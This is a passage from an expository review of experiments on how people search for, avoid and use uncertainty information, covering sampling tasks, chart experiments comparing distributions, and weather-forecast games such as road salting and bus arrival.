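Among participants who paid for forecasts and saw the lowest one first, those who rarely bought another left the circuit on in 69% of the cases where the wind went too high, compared with 34% for the rest. The people who rarely bought another finished with an average bonus of −15 cents, while the others earned 81 cents. Matzen and colleagues doubt that such a small price would deter real grid operators from buying more forecasts.

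### Sampling until every outcome has appeared

In a *sampling task*, each of two boxes on a screen represents a gamble with unknown prizes and odds. Each click on a box draws one outcome for free, and participants can click as often as they like before making one choice that usually counts for money. People typically draw rather few samples, as noted in several works, including *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience*.

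Spektor and Wulff (2024), in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, analysed more than a million of these clicks, made by over 2,500 people in 55 studies. They compared three accounts of which box a person clicks next. The person may pick the box that has paid more so far, the box whose average they know less precisely, or a box with an outcome they have not yet seen. The first account matched 51.5% of clicks, hardly better than chance, the second 58.6%, and the third 62.9%.

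The preference for unseen outcomes was strongest when one remained to be found. When people had seen both outcomes of one gamble and only one of the other's two, 73.5% of their clicks were consistent with searching for the missing outcome. Once they had seen all four, they mostly switched to estimating the averages. People partly learned from experience that unseen outcomes existed, since they searched for them more after their first problem with four different outcomes.

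Simon distinguished between knowing which outcomes are possible and knowing how probable they are. People seem to want the list of possibilities first, and some of them stop there. Rare outcomes turned up unusually often toward the end of a search, as they would if some people stopped as soon as they had seen one. Stopping at that point distorts what people learn. Suppose an outcome has a true chance of 10% and a person clicks until she sees it. If it first appears on the nth click, it makes up 1/n of her sample, and over many such searches that share averages about 26%. A person who stops before seeing the outcome will make the opposite error and think it impossible.

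Others seem to fix the number of clicks in advance. Sample sizes of 11 or more ended in 0 more often than in any other digit. Of the samples whose size ended in 0, 43.8% were split evenly between the boxes, about three times the share expected by chance. Spektor and Wulff suggest that people do this to make the arithmetic easier. They lose little by it, but they stop without regard to what they have seen. About a third of people fitted none of the three accounts of where to click next.

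People sample more when they have more to learn. In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, participants took more samples when they began with less information and when the two options were closer, just as the people who read free wind forecasts did.

### Odds first, or rewards first?

The behavioural scientist Uma Karmarkar and her colleagues studied which kind of information people want to see first. According to UC San Diego's *Risk or Reward*, they ran 11 experiments with more than 6,700 participants. In some, people saw a digital scratch card and chose to uncover either the prize or the chance of winning it. In another, they could first check either whether a hotel had rooms available or what the rooms offered. Roughly 60% to 70% wanted to know the odds first.

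This seems to contradict Huber's finding that few people ask for probabilities, but the tasks differed. Karmarkar's participants knew that the odds were available and only had to put two items in order, while Huber's had to think of asking. Both results probably mean that many people will look at uncertainty information in front of them but do not miss it when it is absent. If a forecast app hides the range behind a tap, some readers who would have looked at it will therefore not see it.

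Looking at the odds first also made people less likely to buy the lottery ticket, and some walked away before seeing the prize. A company that wants to sell tickets therefore has a reason to show the prize first.

Karmarkar found that the preference for seeing odds first was stronger in people with more *ambiguity aversion*, the dislike of unknown probabilities that made Ellsberg's participants avoid the unknown urn. Stated odds remove the ambiguity these people dislike. But knowing the odds also helps people without that dislike. If every mixture of red and black in the unknown urn is equally likely, a person who learns the mixture before choosing her colour can bet on the more common one, which raises her chance of winning $100 from 50% to about 75%. Wanting the odds is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity aversion.

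### Unwelcome news

People sometimes turn down information that is freely available to them. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews the research and sets two conditions for active avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and she must either have free access to it or be willing to avoid it even if access were free. The manager who never taps the screen because it takes time does not meet the second condition. She would meet it if she left the range hidden because she wanted to go home and feared what it might show.

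People avoid information because bad news is unpleasant in itself, may threaten a belief they value, and may oblige them to act. Investors, for example, check their portfolios less often after the market has fallen. In one study of families with a history of hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, only 43% of participants asked for the result of their genetic test. Golman and colleagues also count inattention, biased interpretation and forgetting as forms of avoidance. The same motives could therefore lead people to misread or underweight information, as well as to not look at it.

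The wish to avoid bad news doesn't explain the results from active information search very well. People with that wish would avoid thinking about what could go wrong, but most of Huber's participants looked for ways to deal with a bad outcome. Huber and Huber's second experiment also counts against this explanation, since hope for a favourable answer did not lead people to ask. Avoidance is more plausible for a medical result that people can do little about than for a forecast they can act on right away.

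### Whether people dislike uncertainty itself

The evidence that people generally dislike uncertainty information is weak, though forecasters and officials sometimes leave it out because they think the public dislikes it. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants learned about a simulated environment by choosing between better-known and lesser-known options. They usually chose the lesser-known option and avoided it only when they were very uncertain about both. Avoiding it in those cases made their decisions faster without impairing what they learned.

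*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice, predicted an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said that they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. They apparently disliked advisers who lacked confidence, and an adviser can show confidence while still saying that the event could go either way.

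Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found something similar for published statistics. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website, on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Readers who saw a statement of uncertainty perceived the number as less certain. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than figures. The experiments measured trust, so readers who trusted a number shown with a range may still have used only the number.

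In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral consequences of probabilistic precision* found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering more information. But when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, putting a number on their judgement made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating.

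## Experiments with charts that compare two distributions

People can discount uncertainty even when a chart displays it. If two curves show the likely scores of two teams, a reader may look at how far apart the curves' centres are and ignore how wide they are. Chart researchers call this the *visual distance heuristic*, a form of attribute substitution.

### A player for sale

In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested the heuristic with a game like fantasy sports. Each chart showed two bell-shaped forecasts of a team's score, one with a new player and one without. The team won $3.17 million in game money if it scored at least 100 points, and participants could improve its chances by paying $1 million for the new player. The 622 online participants each made 32 of these decisions and learned after each one whether their team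 had won. They earned $1 in real money, plus 8 cents for every million in their game account above a set level.

Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of the prize, worth 1.585 million on average. If p is the chance of winning with the player, buying is worth (3.17p − 1) million on average, so it is better when p is above 81.5%. On the chart, p is the share of the player's curve beyond a line at 100 points. Participants could therefore work out the best choice, which Hullman and colleagues require before calling a choice flawed.

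Participants also estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player than without. This is the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random outcome from one group beats a random outcome from the other. It measures effect size, which is how large a difference is relative to the spread of outcomes. A player who gives the team an 81.5% chance of reaching 100 points has a probability of superiority of only 74%, because the score without the player also varies, whereas the 100-point threshold is fixed.

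Each participant saw one of four kinds of chart:

- an interval containing 95% of the possible scores
- a density plot, a smooth curve that is higher where scores are more likely
- a *quantile dotplot*, which shows the distribution as 20 equally likely dots
- a *hypothetical outcome plot*, an animation that shows one possible score per team in each frame

For half of the decisions, the chart also had a line marking each average. The best way to decide is easiest to see with the dotplot, where the participant should buy if at least 17 of the player's 20 dots are beyond the line at 100, since 16 dots represent only 80%.

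### Why the distance misleads

Kale and colleagues drew all the charts on the same axis but set the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores to either 5 points (low spread) or 15 points (high spread). For a player at the 74% threshold, the averages are 0.64 standard deviations apart, or about 3.2 points at low spread and 9.6 points at high spread. The same improvement therefore looks three times as large on the high-spread chart.

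A reader who buys whenever the averages are more than 9.6 points apart makes the right choice on every high-spread chart, but she never buys at low spread, because even the best player, with a probability of superiority of 95%, raises the average by only 8.2 points. A reader with a cut-off of 3.2 points buys too often at high spread. She pays for players who raise the chance of winning to only 62%, which leaves her about 0.62 million worse off on average than if she had kept her money.

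How much a single cut-off harms decisions depends on where it is set. The game had eight players with probabilities of superiority from 55% to 95%, and half of them were worth buying. Suppose the probabilities were 55%, 61%, 67%, 72%, 77%, 85%, 91% and 95%, and each appeared once at each spread.

| Buys if the gap is more than | At low spread | At high spread | Share of the value of information |
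|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 points | Always right | Buys three players not worth the price | 72% |
| 5 points | Misses one player worth buying | Buys two players not worth the price | 85% |
| 9.6 points | Never buys | Always right | 50% |

A person can therefore ignore the spread and still get most of the chart's benefit, provided her cut-off is somewhere in the middle.

### What the participants decided

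Kale and colleagues measured bias by estimating the chance of winning at which the average participant was as likely to buy as not. On charts without marked averages, this chance was 0.6 percentage points above the optimal threshold when spread was low, so participants were almost unbiased. When spread was high, it was 9.5 points below the threshold, so they bought much too readily.

In terms of distance, the average participant switched to buying when the averages were about 3.3 points apart at low spread and 6.2 points apart at high spread. Someone who looked only at distance would switch at the same point both times, and an ideal reader would switch at 3.2 and 9.6 points. The average participant therefore accounted for the spread, but not enough. The same result could also come from a mix of people who used one distance throughout and people who read the chart correctly.

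The mistakes at high spread cost fairly little. Buying a player who gives a 72% chance of winning loses about 0.3 million compared with not buying, and the loss shrinks to zero as the chance approaches 81.5%.

Marking the averages with lines had small effects, mostly in the direction that the distance heuristic predicts. The lines made the average participant about 1.7 percentage points more reluctant to buy at low spread and about 2.1 points more eager at high spread. The switching distances moved closer together, to about 3.5 and 5.5 points. For individual charts, the effect was reliable in only two cases. The lines removed a bias toward buying too readily with the dotplot at low spread, and they worsened an existing bias with the interval at high spread.

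Kale and colleagues think these effects understate how much an emphasis on averages can mislead. Readers can find the centre of a symmetrical chart without help, and an added line stands out only in the animation. Of the 67 participants who started with marked averages and relied on them, 44 still tried to locate the averages by eye after the lines disappeared.

### What they estimated, and how they said they did it

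With every kind of chart, participants underestimated the probability of superiority. When the averages were not marked, the average error ranged from 8.6 percentage points with dotplots to 14.8 with intervals. These errors are large, since a reader who halved the log odds of every true value, as in the earlier example where 95% becomes about 81%, would be off by at most 15 points, and by closer to 10 on average over this range of true values. Marking the averages changed the error by at most 1.5 points.

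After each half of the game, participants described how they had used the charts. Kale and colleagues excluded 180 people who gave no specifics and categorized the strategies of the other 442. They counted each person under every strategy that person mentioned, so the categories overlap.

| Chart | Average error in estimates | Mentioned distance but not spread | Related distance to spread | Switched strategies |
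|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot | 8.6 points | 58% | 5% | 21% |
| Density plot | 12.4 points | 62% | 10% | 23% |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | 14.0 points | 64% | 7% | 40% |
| Interval | 14.8 points | 65% | 10% | 31% |
| All | not given | 62% | 8% | 29% |

Another 36% of participants looked at how much of a distribution lay beyond the line at 100, which is the right approach to the decision. Kale and colleagues suspected that some of them also gave that proportion as their estimate of the probability of superiority. But that mistake would raise estimates, giving 81.5% when the truth was 74%, so it can't explain why people's answers were too low.

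The animated plots did worse than the researchers expected. Viewers can estimate the probability of superiority by counting the frames in which the team scores more with the player, but only 19 of the 121 people who saw the plots reported doing so. Getting a precise estimate this way also takes time. Someone who watches only eight frames can estimate the probability only to the nearest eighth. If the frames were independent draws and the true probability were 74%, that estimate would typically be off by about 16 points.

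These reports are weaker evidence than the choices because they cover only what people were aware of and chose to write down in a sentence or two. Someone who writes "I looked at how far to the right the red one was" may have allowed for the width of the curves without mentioning it. Only 8% of participants said they related distance to spread, but the average switching distance almost doubled when the spread tripled. The 62% is thus better read as the share who thought of the task in terms of distance than as the share who ignored uncertainty. The game's line at 100 may also have influenced the strategies by leading people to compare the curves with it.

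### Scoring the answers against an ideal reader

Participants who made poor estimates often made good decisions. Kale and colleagues suggested that people may use different rules for the two tasks, or that they perceive a probability one way but weigh it differently when they choose. They also noted that the experiment paid participants for good decisions but not for accurate estimates.

Wu and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by converting both kinds of answer into game money. They calculated that an ideal player would expect 1.57 million per decision without the charts (the rational baseline) and 1.77 million with them (the rational benchmark), a gain of 0.20 million. Under the stated payoffs, never buying is worth 1.585 million, slightly more than their baseline. Over the whole game, reading the charts would raise an ideal player's pay by 51 cents, from $1.66 to $2.17. That is a much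 stronger incentive than in their salting example, where reading the display raised expected pay by 2.5%.

The participants' decisions scored above the baseline and fairly close to the benchmark. Wu and colleagues then asked what participants would have earned by acting on their own estimates. Every probability of superiority in the game corresponds to one chance of winning, so each estimate implies a decision to buy or not. These implied decisions earned less than the actual decisions and scored closer to the baseline.

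To find out why, Wu and colleagues divided the shortfall into two parts:

- *Belief loss* is the value a person loses because she gives the same answer to charts that call for different choices.
- *Optimisation loss* is the value she loses because her answers do distinguish the charts but she doesn't turn them into the best choice.

Suppose a participant estimates 55% for every player not worth buying and 65% for every player worth buying. Both figures are below 74%, so if she acts on them she never buys and earns the baseline. But an assistant who knew her habits could buy whenever she said 65% and earn the benchmark, so her whole loss is optimisation loss. A participant who estimates 70% for every chart also earns the baseline, but nobody could earn more from her answers, so her whole loss is belief loss.

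Wu and colleagues grouped the estimates into bands two points wide, worked out which choice had the best payoff for the charts behind each band, and scored those choices. They scored considerably higher than the unadjusted estimates. The score was highest for dotplots, which had the least belief loss, and lowest for animated plots. The choices based on the estimates scored about the same as people's actual decisions, which suggests that people had extracted much of the information and decided almost as well as it allowed. They had trouble expressing that information as a probability of superiority, which is harder to see on the chart than the chance of winning and isn't needed for the decision.

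This weakens the suggestion that people perceive probabilities differently from how they weigh them. To test that idea, participants would have had to estimate the quantity that determined the payoff, such as how much the player improved the chance of winning.

The method has two limits. Wu and colleagues used responses simulated from the statistical models that Kale and colleagues had fitted, so any flaw in those models carries over. The division of losses also reveals little about yes-or-no decisions. When people do better than the baseline, no reinterpretation of "buy" and "don't buy" can raise their score, so the method counts the whole shortfall as belief loss. Someone who saw the right probability and was too fond of buying would appear to have misread the chart. (Optimisation loss here is also broader than in the later scheme by Hullman and colleagues, because it includes errors in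 revising beliefs.)

### How much of the satisficing account survives

Kale and colleagues concluded that most of their participants satisficed, using simple rules instead of the best strategy. The reanalysis found good decisions, but these are compatible with the distance heuristic. A reader who ignores the spread and uses a cut-off of 5 points still gets about 85% of the value of the charts. Participants could also have found a workable cut-off, since they saw the result of each decision.

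If they did settle for such a rule, the choice was reasonable given the effort that closer attention takes. The remaining 15% of the value was only about 7 cents over a game that took 16 minutes on average.

The game can't show whether these readers satisficed in Simon's sense or mistook the gap between the averages for the answer, because they would play the same way in either case. Higher stakes might separate the two explanations, but Kale and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed. In pilot studies, they had varied the prize relative to the price, and the chance of winning without the player, and found that this made little difference to how well the charts supported decisions. They also cited earlier research in which workers on the same platform did not respond to changes in pay.

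The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that many people think about such charts in terms of distance and, on average, adjust too little for the spread. This underweighting did little harm to their results in the game.

### An interval for the average, taken for an interval for the outcome

Chart readers can also go wrong by relying on an interval that doesn't describe the quantity they are judging. A *confidence interval* gives a range for an estimated average, and a *predictive interval* gives a range for a single future outcome. With more data, the confidence interval keeps shrinking, while the predictive interval approaches a width set by the natural variation of the outcomes.

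Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, compared the two in a game where the participant and an equally skilled opponent each slide a boulder on ice, and the one whose boulder goes further wins 250 "Ice Dollars". An ordinary boulder slides 100 metres on average and a special one 104, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The special boulder therefore beats an ordinary one 57% of the time, and renting it is worth 17.5 Ice Dollars on average, or 7% of the prize.

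The charts summarised 1,000 slides of each boulder. The 95% predictive interval reached 30 metres to either side of the average, and the 95% confidence interval reached less than one metre. To convert the confidence interval into the predictive interval, a reader would have to multiply its width by the square root of 1,000, about 32.

The first experiment recruited about 2,400 people, of whom 1,743 remained after an attention check. Those who saw confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average for the special boulder and thought it would win 86% of the time, compared with 50 Ice Dollars and 67% for those who saw predictive intervals. When the caption described both intervals, the offers were 72 and 54 respectively, so the written explanation closed only part of the gap.

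Both groups offered far more than 17.5, but the amounts themselves are weak evidence because the slider for the offer started at 250 and participants received the same payment whatever they answered. The difference between the groups is better evidence, since the same slider and payment applied to both.

A second experiment, with 1,830 people after exclusions, added two charts: an animation of single slides, and the confidence intervals drawn on the wider axis of the predictive chart. The second chart and the predictive chart therefore showed the two averages the same distance apart on the page and differed only in the length of their bars. People offered 70 Ice Dollars on average with the short bars and 52 with the long ones, and their estimates of the chance of winning also differed considerably, which would not happen if everyone judged by distance alone.

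That is good evidence that people do judge a gap against the bars around it. Here the habit led them to misread the uncertainty information, because the bars didn't show how much individual slides vary.

Hofman and colleagues also asked participants to show where they expected 100 slides of each boulder to end, by placing balls in 20 distance bins. Participants who had seen predictive intervals or animations placed balls with an average standard deviation of about 17.5 metres, slightly more than the true 15.3. For those who had seen confidence intervals, the average was about 11. Someone who took the confidence interval as the range of single slides would have shown a standard deviation of about half a metre, so these participants evidently knew that slides vary more than that, but they corrected by too little.

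Confidence intervals also made people less sensitive to the size of the effect. Half of the participants were shown a stronger special boulder, which slid 116 metres on average and won 76% of the time instead of 57%. Among people who saw predictive intervals or animations, estimates of the chance of winning were about 10 points higher for this boulder than for the weaker one. Among people who saw confidence intervals, they were only 3 points higher, partly because many people in that group put even the weaker boulder's chance close to 100%, which left little room for higher estimates.

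An earlier study had found that people estimated such chances more accurately from animated outcomes than from predictive intervals, but Hofman and colleagues found no difference. They suspect that their questions gave a hint, because participants first estimated the chance of winning with the ordinary boulder, which is 50%, and could then infer that the chance with the special one must be higher.

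### Charts where the easy comparison is the right one

A designer can try to make a chart so that people who answer an easier question than the one asked still get the right answer. In *Croissant Charts*, Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla (2026) tested this with 808 people, who compared pairs of distributions for two chemicals in seawater and said which chemical was more likely to be at or below a marked concentration. The right answer was always the chemical whose distribution had the smaller spread.

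In a pilot study with 601 other people, those who saw density plots reported comparing the curves' heights, their areas, or their widths and slopes. Normally, all density curves in a chart have the same area, so a narrower curve is taller, and comparing heights happens to give the right answer to this question. Authors sometimes stretch or squash the curves to the same height to save space, and then comparing heights no longer works. In the main experiment, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high with equal areas as with equal heights.

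Some readers in the pilot did look at the spread but thought that a wider curve meant a higher probability, when in this task it meant a lower one. A researcher who records only whether people mention the spread will miss this kind of error.

People who saw dotplots mostly counted dots, and rescaling made almost no difference to them. They had trouble only when the two standard deviations were nearly equal (4.5 and 5), and then they did worse than readers of any other chart. Each of the 20 dots stands for 5%, which is too coarse for such a comparison. For example, the probabilities of a value falling below a level 5 units above the centre are 86.7% and 84.1%, a difference of about half a dot.

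Fygenson and colleagues therefore designed the "croissant chart", a density curve cut into vertical slices of equal probability with a dot in each. With 20 slices and equal heights, it at least doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with a plain density curve, for every pair of spreads tested. Rescaling still made its readers less accurate, and the dotplot was still better in most comparisons.

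A simple visual rule can also give the best decision when a chart shows a single forecast. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) ran experiments in which 923 people faced the same power-line decision as in the study of paid forecasts, but with different payoffs. A correct decision earned 5 cents, a shutdown cost 2 cents, and leaving the line on in a high wind cost 10 cents. If p is the chance of high wind, shutting down earns 5p − 2 cents on average and leaving the line on earns 5 − 15p, so shutting down is better when p is above 35%.

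The chart showed an interval containing the middle 50% of the forecasts. The interval's upper edge crosses the danger line when the chance of high wind exceeds 25%. The experimenters used only chances of 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, so someone who shuts down whenever the interval crosses the line makes the best choice every time without estimating a probability. With a 95% interval, someone following the same rule would shut down whenever the chance exceeded 2.5%, and in earlier experiments people were indeed more cautious with 95% intervals than with 50% ones.

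This is useful in a chart but makes an experiment harder to interpret. Participants who judged the chance of high wind would make the same choices as participants who only checked for a crossing, so the choices alone can't show how well anyone understood the interval.

### From one game to other decisions

Researchers often assume that a chart people read accurately in one setting will help them make decisions in others. Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, calls this the "optimistic atomicity assumption" and counts his own 2020 study among the work that tried to separate reading a chart from deciding with it. He argues that the two can't be separated cleanly, because the payoffs determine which feature of the distribution a reader needs to find.

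The player game shows what he means. If the prize were $10 million instead of $3.17 million and a player still cost $1 million, buying would be right whenever the chance of winning exceeded 60%, which is true of all but the weakest of the eight players in the earlier table. Someone who bought every player without looking at a chart would lose only about $0.04 million per decision compared with an ideal reader. The reader who buys when the averages are more than 5 points apart, and who did well before, would lose about $0.43 million unless she lowered her cut-off. She would read the charts the same way in both games, but if she kept her old cut-off, she would do better in the second game by ignoring the charts and buying every player.

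Kale also warns against comparing results directly across experiments such as the player game and the boulder game. Participants in the player game chose whether to buy at a fixed price, while those in the boulder game named a price. The two groups also had to read different quantities from different charts. An interval may therefore produce a large error in one game and a small one in the other for reasons unrelated to how people see intervals.

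Kale's argument is conceptual, and he reports no new data on how much results change from one setting to another. But he points out that most experiments of this kind assign payoffs to the participants, and few measure what people in a real setting stand to gain or lose. He names a study of bus forecasts as a rare exception, because the researchers surveyed riders about their preferences before setting the incentives.

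## Experiments with forecasts and stated confidence

Forecasters deciding what to publish want to know whether people make better decisions when they see the uncertainty as well as the best estimate. This is an easier standard than matching an ideal decision-maker, because people can use a forecast badly and still benefit from the extra information. Researchers have mainly tested whether the information helps by using games in which players act on weather forecasts, usually for money. Players generally do better with uncertainty information, but in one series of games they would have done better still by ignoring every forecast and making the same choice each night.

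### Salting roads for money

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006), 51 students each ran a company that salted a city's roads. The city paid the company 30,000 tokens a month, and salt cost 1,000 tokens a night. If a road froze without salt, the company paid a penalty that ranged from 2,000 tokens for a Saturday night to 10,000 for a Wednesday night, depending on the next morning's traffic. Each student played three games of 30 nights and received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left in one game picked at random.

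Every student saw a forecast of the night's low temperature. One group of 17 learned only that the forecasts missed by about 2°F on average and that the size of the miss varied. A group of 19 also saw each night's standard error, the range around the forecast that had a two-thirds chance of containing the actual low. The other 15 saw the standard error and the chance of frost.

Salting is worthwhile when the chance of frost is higher than the cost of salt divided by the penalty for frost on unsalted roads. That threshold is 10% on a Wednesday and 50% on a Saturday. On a Wednesday, the forecast's standard error can change the best choice. If the forecast is 36°F, four degrees above freezing, a standard error of 2 degrees means a 2.3% chance of frost, and leaving the roads unsalted costs 228 tokens on average. With a standard error of 4 degrees, the chance is 15.9% and the average cost is 1,587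 tokens, more than the salt costs. On a Saturday, the standard error makes no difference, because the chance of frost exceeds 50% only when the forecast is below freezing.

| Information | Expected profit | Typical swing from luck | Profit with the weather that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast low only | 14,180 | 6,800 | 14,530 |
| With standard error | 15,590 | 5,700 | 14,530 |
| With standard error and chance of frost | 15,840 | 5,800 | 14,690 |

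Expected profit is calculated from the probabilities on the night of each decision, regardless of the weather that followed. Students who saw the standard error had about 10% more expected profit and took less risk. Stating the chance of frost as well added very little.

The students' actual profits hardly differed. They all faced the same weather, so luck did not average out across them, and it typically changed profits by about four times the gain from the information. Expected profit is therefore the fairer measure. But a student who judged by results would have had no reason to think the standard error helped. In the last game, the group given the most information earned the least, 3,670 tokens against 5,530 for the group given only the forecast low.

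The benefit of having the standard error also depended on the forecasts. Roulston and colleagues compared an ideal player with one who salts whenever the forecast is within 2°F of freezing. These players would choose differently on 6 of the 30 nights in the first game, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. The gap in expected profit between students with and without the standard error was largest in the first game and no longer statistically reliable in the last.

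Uncertainty information also helped people in other experiments of this kind. In *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty* (Roulston and Kaplan, 2009), undergraduates earned small rewards for picking the more likely of two temperature outcomes, and those who saw intervals picked it more often. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes a salting game that Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn ran in 2009. Players made better decisions when they saw the chance of frost, except on nights when the chance was low but still high enough to justify salting. When players could choose whether to use the uncertainty information, 85% did. In Huber's studies, few people asked for probabilities without a prompt, so people are probably more likely to use the information when it is offered.

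### When forecasts miss badly

LeClerc ran three more salting experiments at the University of Washington, where Joslyn supervised his work. As in the earlier game with real players, salt cost $1,000 and a freeze on bare roads cost $6,000, so salting was the better choice on average when the chance of a freeze was above 16.7%. The first experiment used the answers of 284 students, who each played 120 nights. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

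One group of students saw only a temperature. Two others also saw the chance of frost, one as a percentage and the other as the number of "days like this" out of 100 on which it would freeze. A fourth group saw the temperature and advice on whether to salt. The table shows how far each group's expected costs exceeded an ideal player's, on average per night. The first two columns of figures cover the 150 students who started with the smaller misses, and the last two cover the 134 who started with the larger ones.

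| Shown with the temperature | Small misses, seen first | Large misses, seen second | Large misses, seen first | Small misses, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage chance of frost | $91 | $355 | $452 | $165 |
| Days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | $400 | $165 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | $382 | $169 |
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | $453 | $179 |
| (Salting every night) | $76 | $0 | $0 | $76 |

Among students whose first forecasts had the smaller errors, being told the chance of frost cut the excess cost by about a third. These students rated their trust in the forecasts at 2.6 to 2.8 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for students who saw only a temperature. But in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, readers' trust fell slightly when a published number came with its uncertainty. The students in the salting game saw dozens of forecasts miss, and a frost does not contradict a forecast that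 gave it a 20% chance.

LeClerc also looked at nights when salting was right with both kinds of forecast. When the misses doubled, students who saw the chance of frost salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%), as they should have, because the stated chance had risen. Students who did not see the chance of frost salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

Among students who started with the larger forecast errors, however, results did not differ reliably by format. Even after the forecasts improved, these students trusted them less than the other students had. Uncertainty information may therefore preserve existing trust without creating it in people whose first experience of the forecasts was bad. Chart researchers often cite a 2012 article by Joslyn and LeClerc that reports the benefits for decisions and trust.

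### What salting every night would have cost

The last row of the table follows from LeClerc's figures. With the larger misses, the chance of frost was never below 26%, so salting every night was the best policy. With the smaller misses, salting every night cost only $76 a night more than ideal play. On average, every group did worse than if it had salted every night, including the groups that saw the exact probability. Groups also did worse in the two later experiments, where average costs were $1,034 to $1,121 a night, compared with $1,000 for always salting.

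The bonus may partly explain this. Students received a dollar in cash for every $1,000 above a final balance of $24,000, which is exactly what a player who salted every night would have had. Salting every night therefore earned no bonus, and neither did losing heavily, so students could gamble on leaving the roads unsalted without risking any cash. LeClerc gives other reasons for the students' readiness to gamble, including that people take more risks when every option is a loss. The bonus applied to all the groups, so it does not invalidate the comparison between formats, but it makes the game a poor test of how cautious people are.

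In describing their strategies, students who saw the chance of frost as a percentage and named a cutoff for salting put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Of the 155 students who saw the chance in either form, 2 mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. The students had evidently read the probabilities but did not work out how high a probability justified salting. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students with the percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature, apparently because some of them found an explicit figure of about 20% reassuring.

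Students who saw only a temperature also allowed for error in the forecast. Their average cutoff for salting was about 34°F, two degrees above freezing. The review *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) cites similar findings that people expect forecasts to be wrong, and by more for days further ahead. People who see only a point estimate therefore already have a rough idea of the uncertainty, and a new display has to improve on that.

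### Advice instead of probabilities

In LeClerc's experiments, one group was advised to salt whenever the chance of frost was 17% or more, so its members did not have to work out a good cutoff themselves. Anyone who followed the advice would have matched the ideal player every night, yet this group did no better than the group given only a temperature.

LeClerc thought that students might distrust a recommendation without reasons. In his next experiment, with 164 students, some read the arithmetic behind the advice and others read why it would pay in the long run. Students given either explanation had costs of about $1,075 a night, compared with $1,082 for advice alone and $1,094 for a temperature alone, and these differences could easily be due to chance. He suggests that people want to apply their own tolerance for risk, and that a recommendation reflects somebody else's.

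In the last experiment, 170 students saw either a temperature alone or a temperature with both advice and the chance of frost. Students who saw all three paid $1,034 to $1,054 a night, and those who saw only the temperature paid $1,121. LeClerc recommends combining advice with the chance of frost, but no group in the experiment saw the chance of frost without advice. In salting experiments with the same formats, adding recommendations brought no improvement over uncertainty estimates alone, according to the conference summary *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*. That fits the first experiment, where students with only the percentage paid about $1,015 a night on the forecasts with smaller errors.

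### Ice, fire and tornadoes

All of these players read their forecasts as text, but graphics don't reliably do better. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a shipping experiment by Mulder and colleagues (2019), who showed people forecasts of ice thickness in three kinds of graph or as a sentence such as "30% chance of ice >1 m thick". Decisions and best guesses did not differ consistently between the four formats. A graph that drew each possible outcome as its own line made the forecast seem more uncertain, although it showed the same information.

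Cheong and colleagues (2016) compared coloured maps with text in an experiment on wildfire evacuation. The two led to similar decisions when people had time to think, but the maps led to better decisions under time pressure. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that temperature forecasts with intervals had several advantages over forecasts of a single temperature.

Showing probabilities on a tornado warning map can change how people respond, mainly where the probability is high. The usual warning in the United States is a polygon that does not show how the danger varies inside it. Miran and colleagues (2019) compared it with maps that coloured each area by its chance of a tornado. Where the chance was above 60%, people reported more concern and fear, and were readier to protect themselves, with the coloured maps than with the polygon. Where it was between 0% and 40%, their ratings were about the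 same. Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2020) found a similar divide at about 50%.

The divide matters because people should take cover long before the chance reaches 50%. If being caught in the open would be a hundred times worse for someone than spending half an hour in the basement, she should go down at 1%. The coloured maps therefore prompted people whose danger was already far above any sensible cutoff, but did little for people at 10% or 20%, who should also have sheltered. The salting players made mistakes in the same range, leaving roads unsalted when the chance of frost was low but high enough to justify salting.

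### Catching a bus

Fernandes and colleagues (2018) ran the study of bus forecasts that Kale singled out for surveying real riders. Participants saw 40 forecasts of when a bus would arrive and chose a minute, from 0 to 30, to be at the stop. Some saw only a predicted time. Others saw the uncertainty as text, an interval, a density curve, a dotplot with 20 or 50 dots, or a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the bus has come by each minute.

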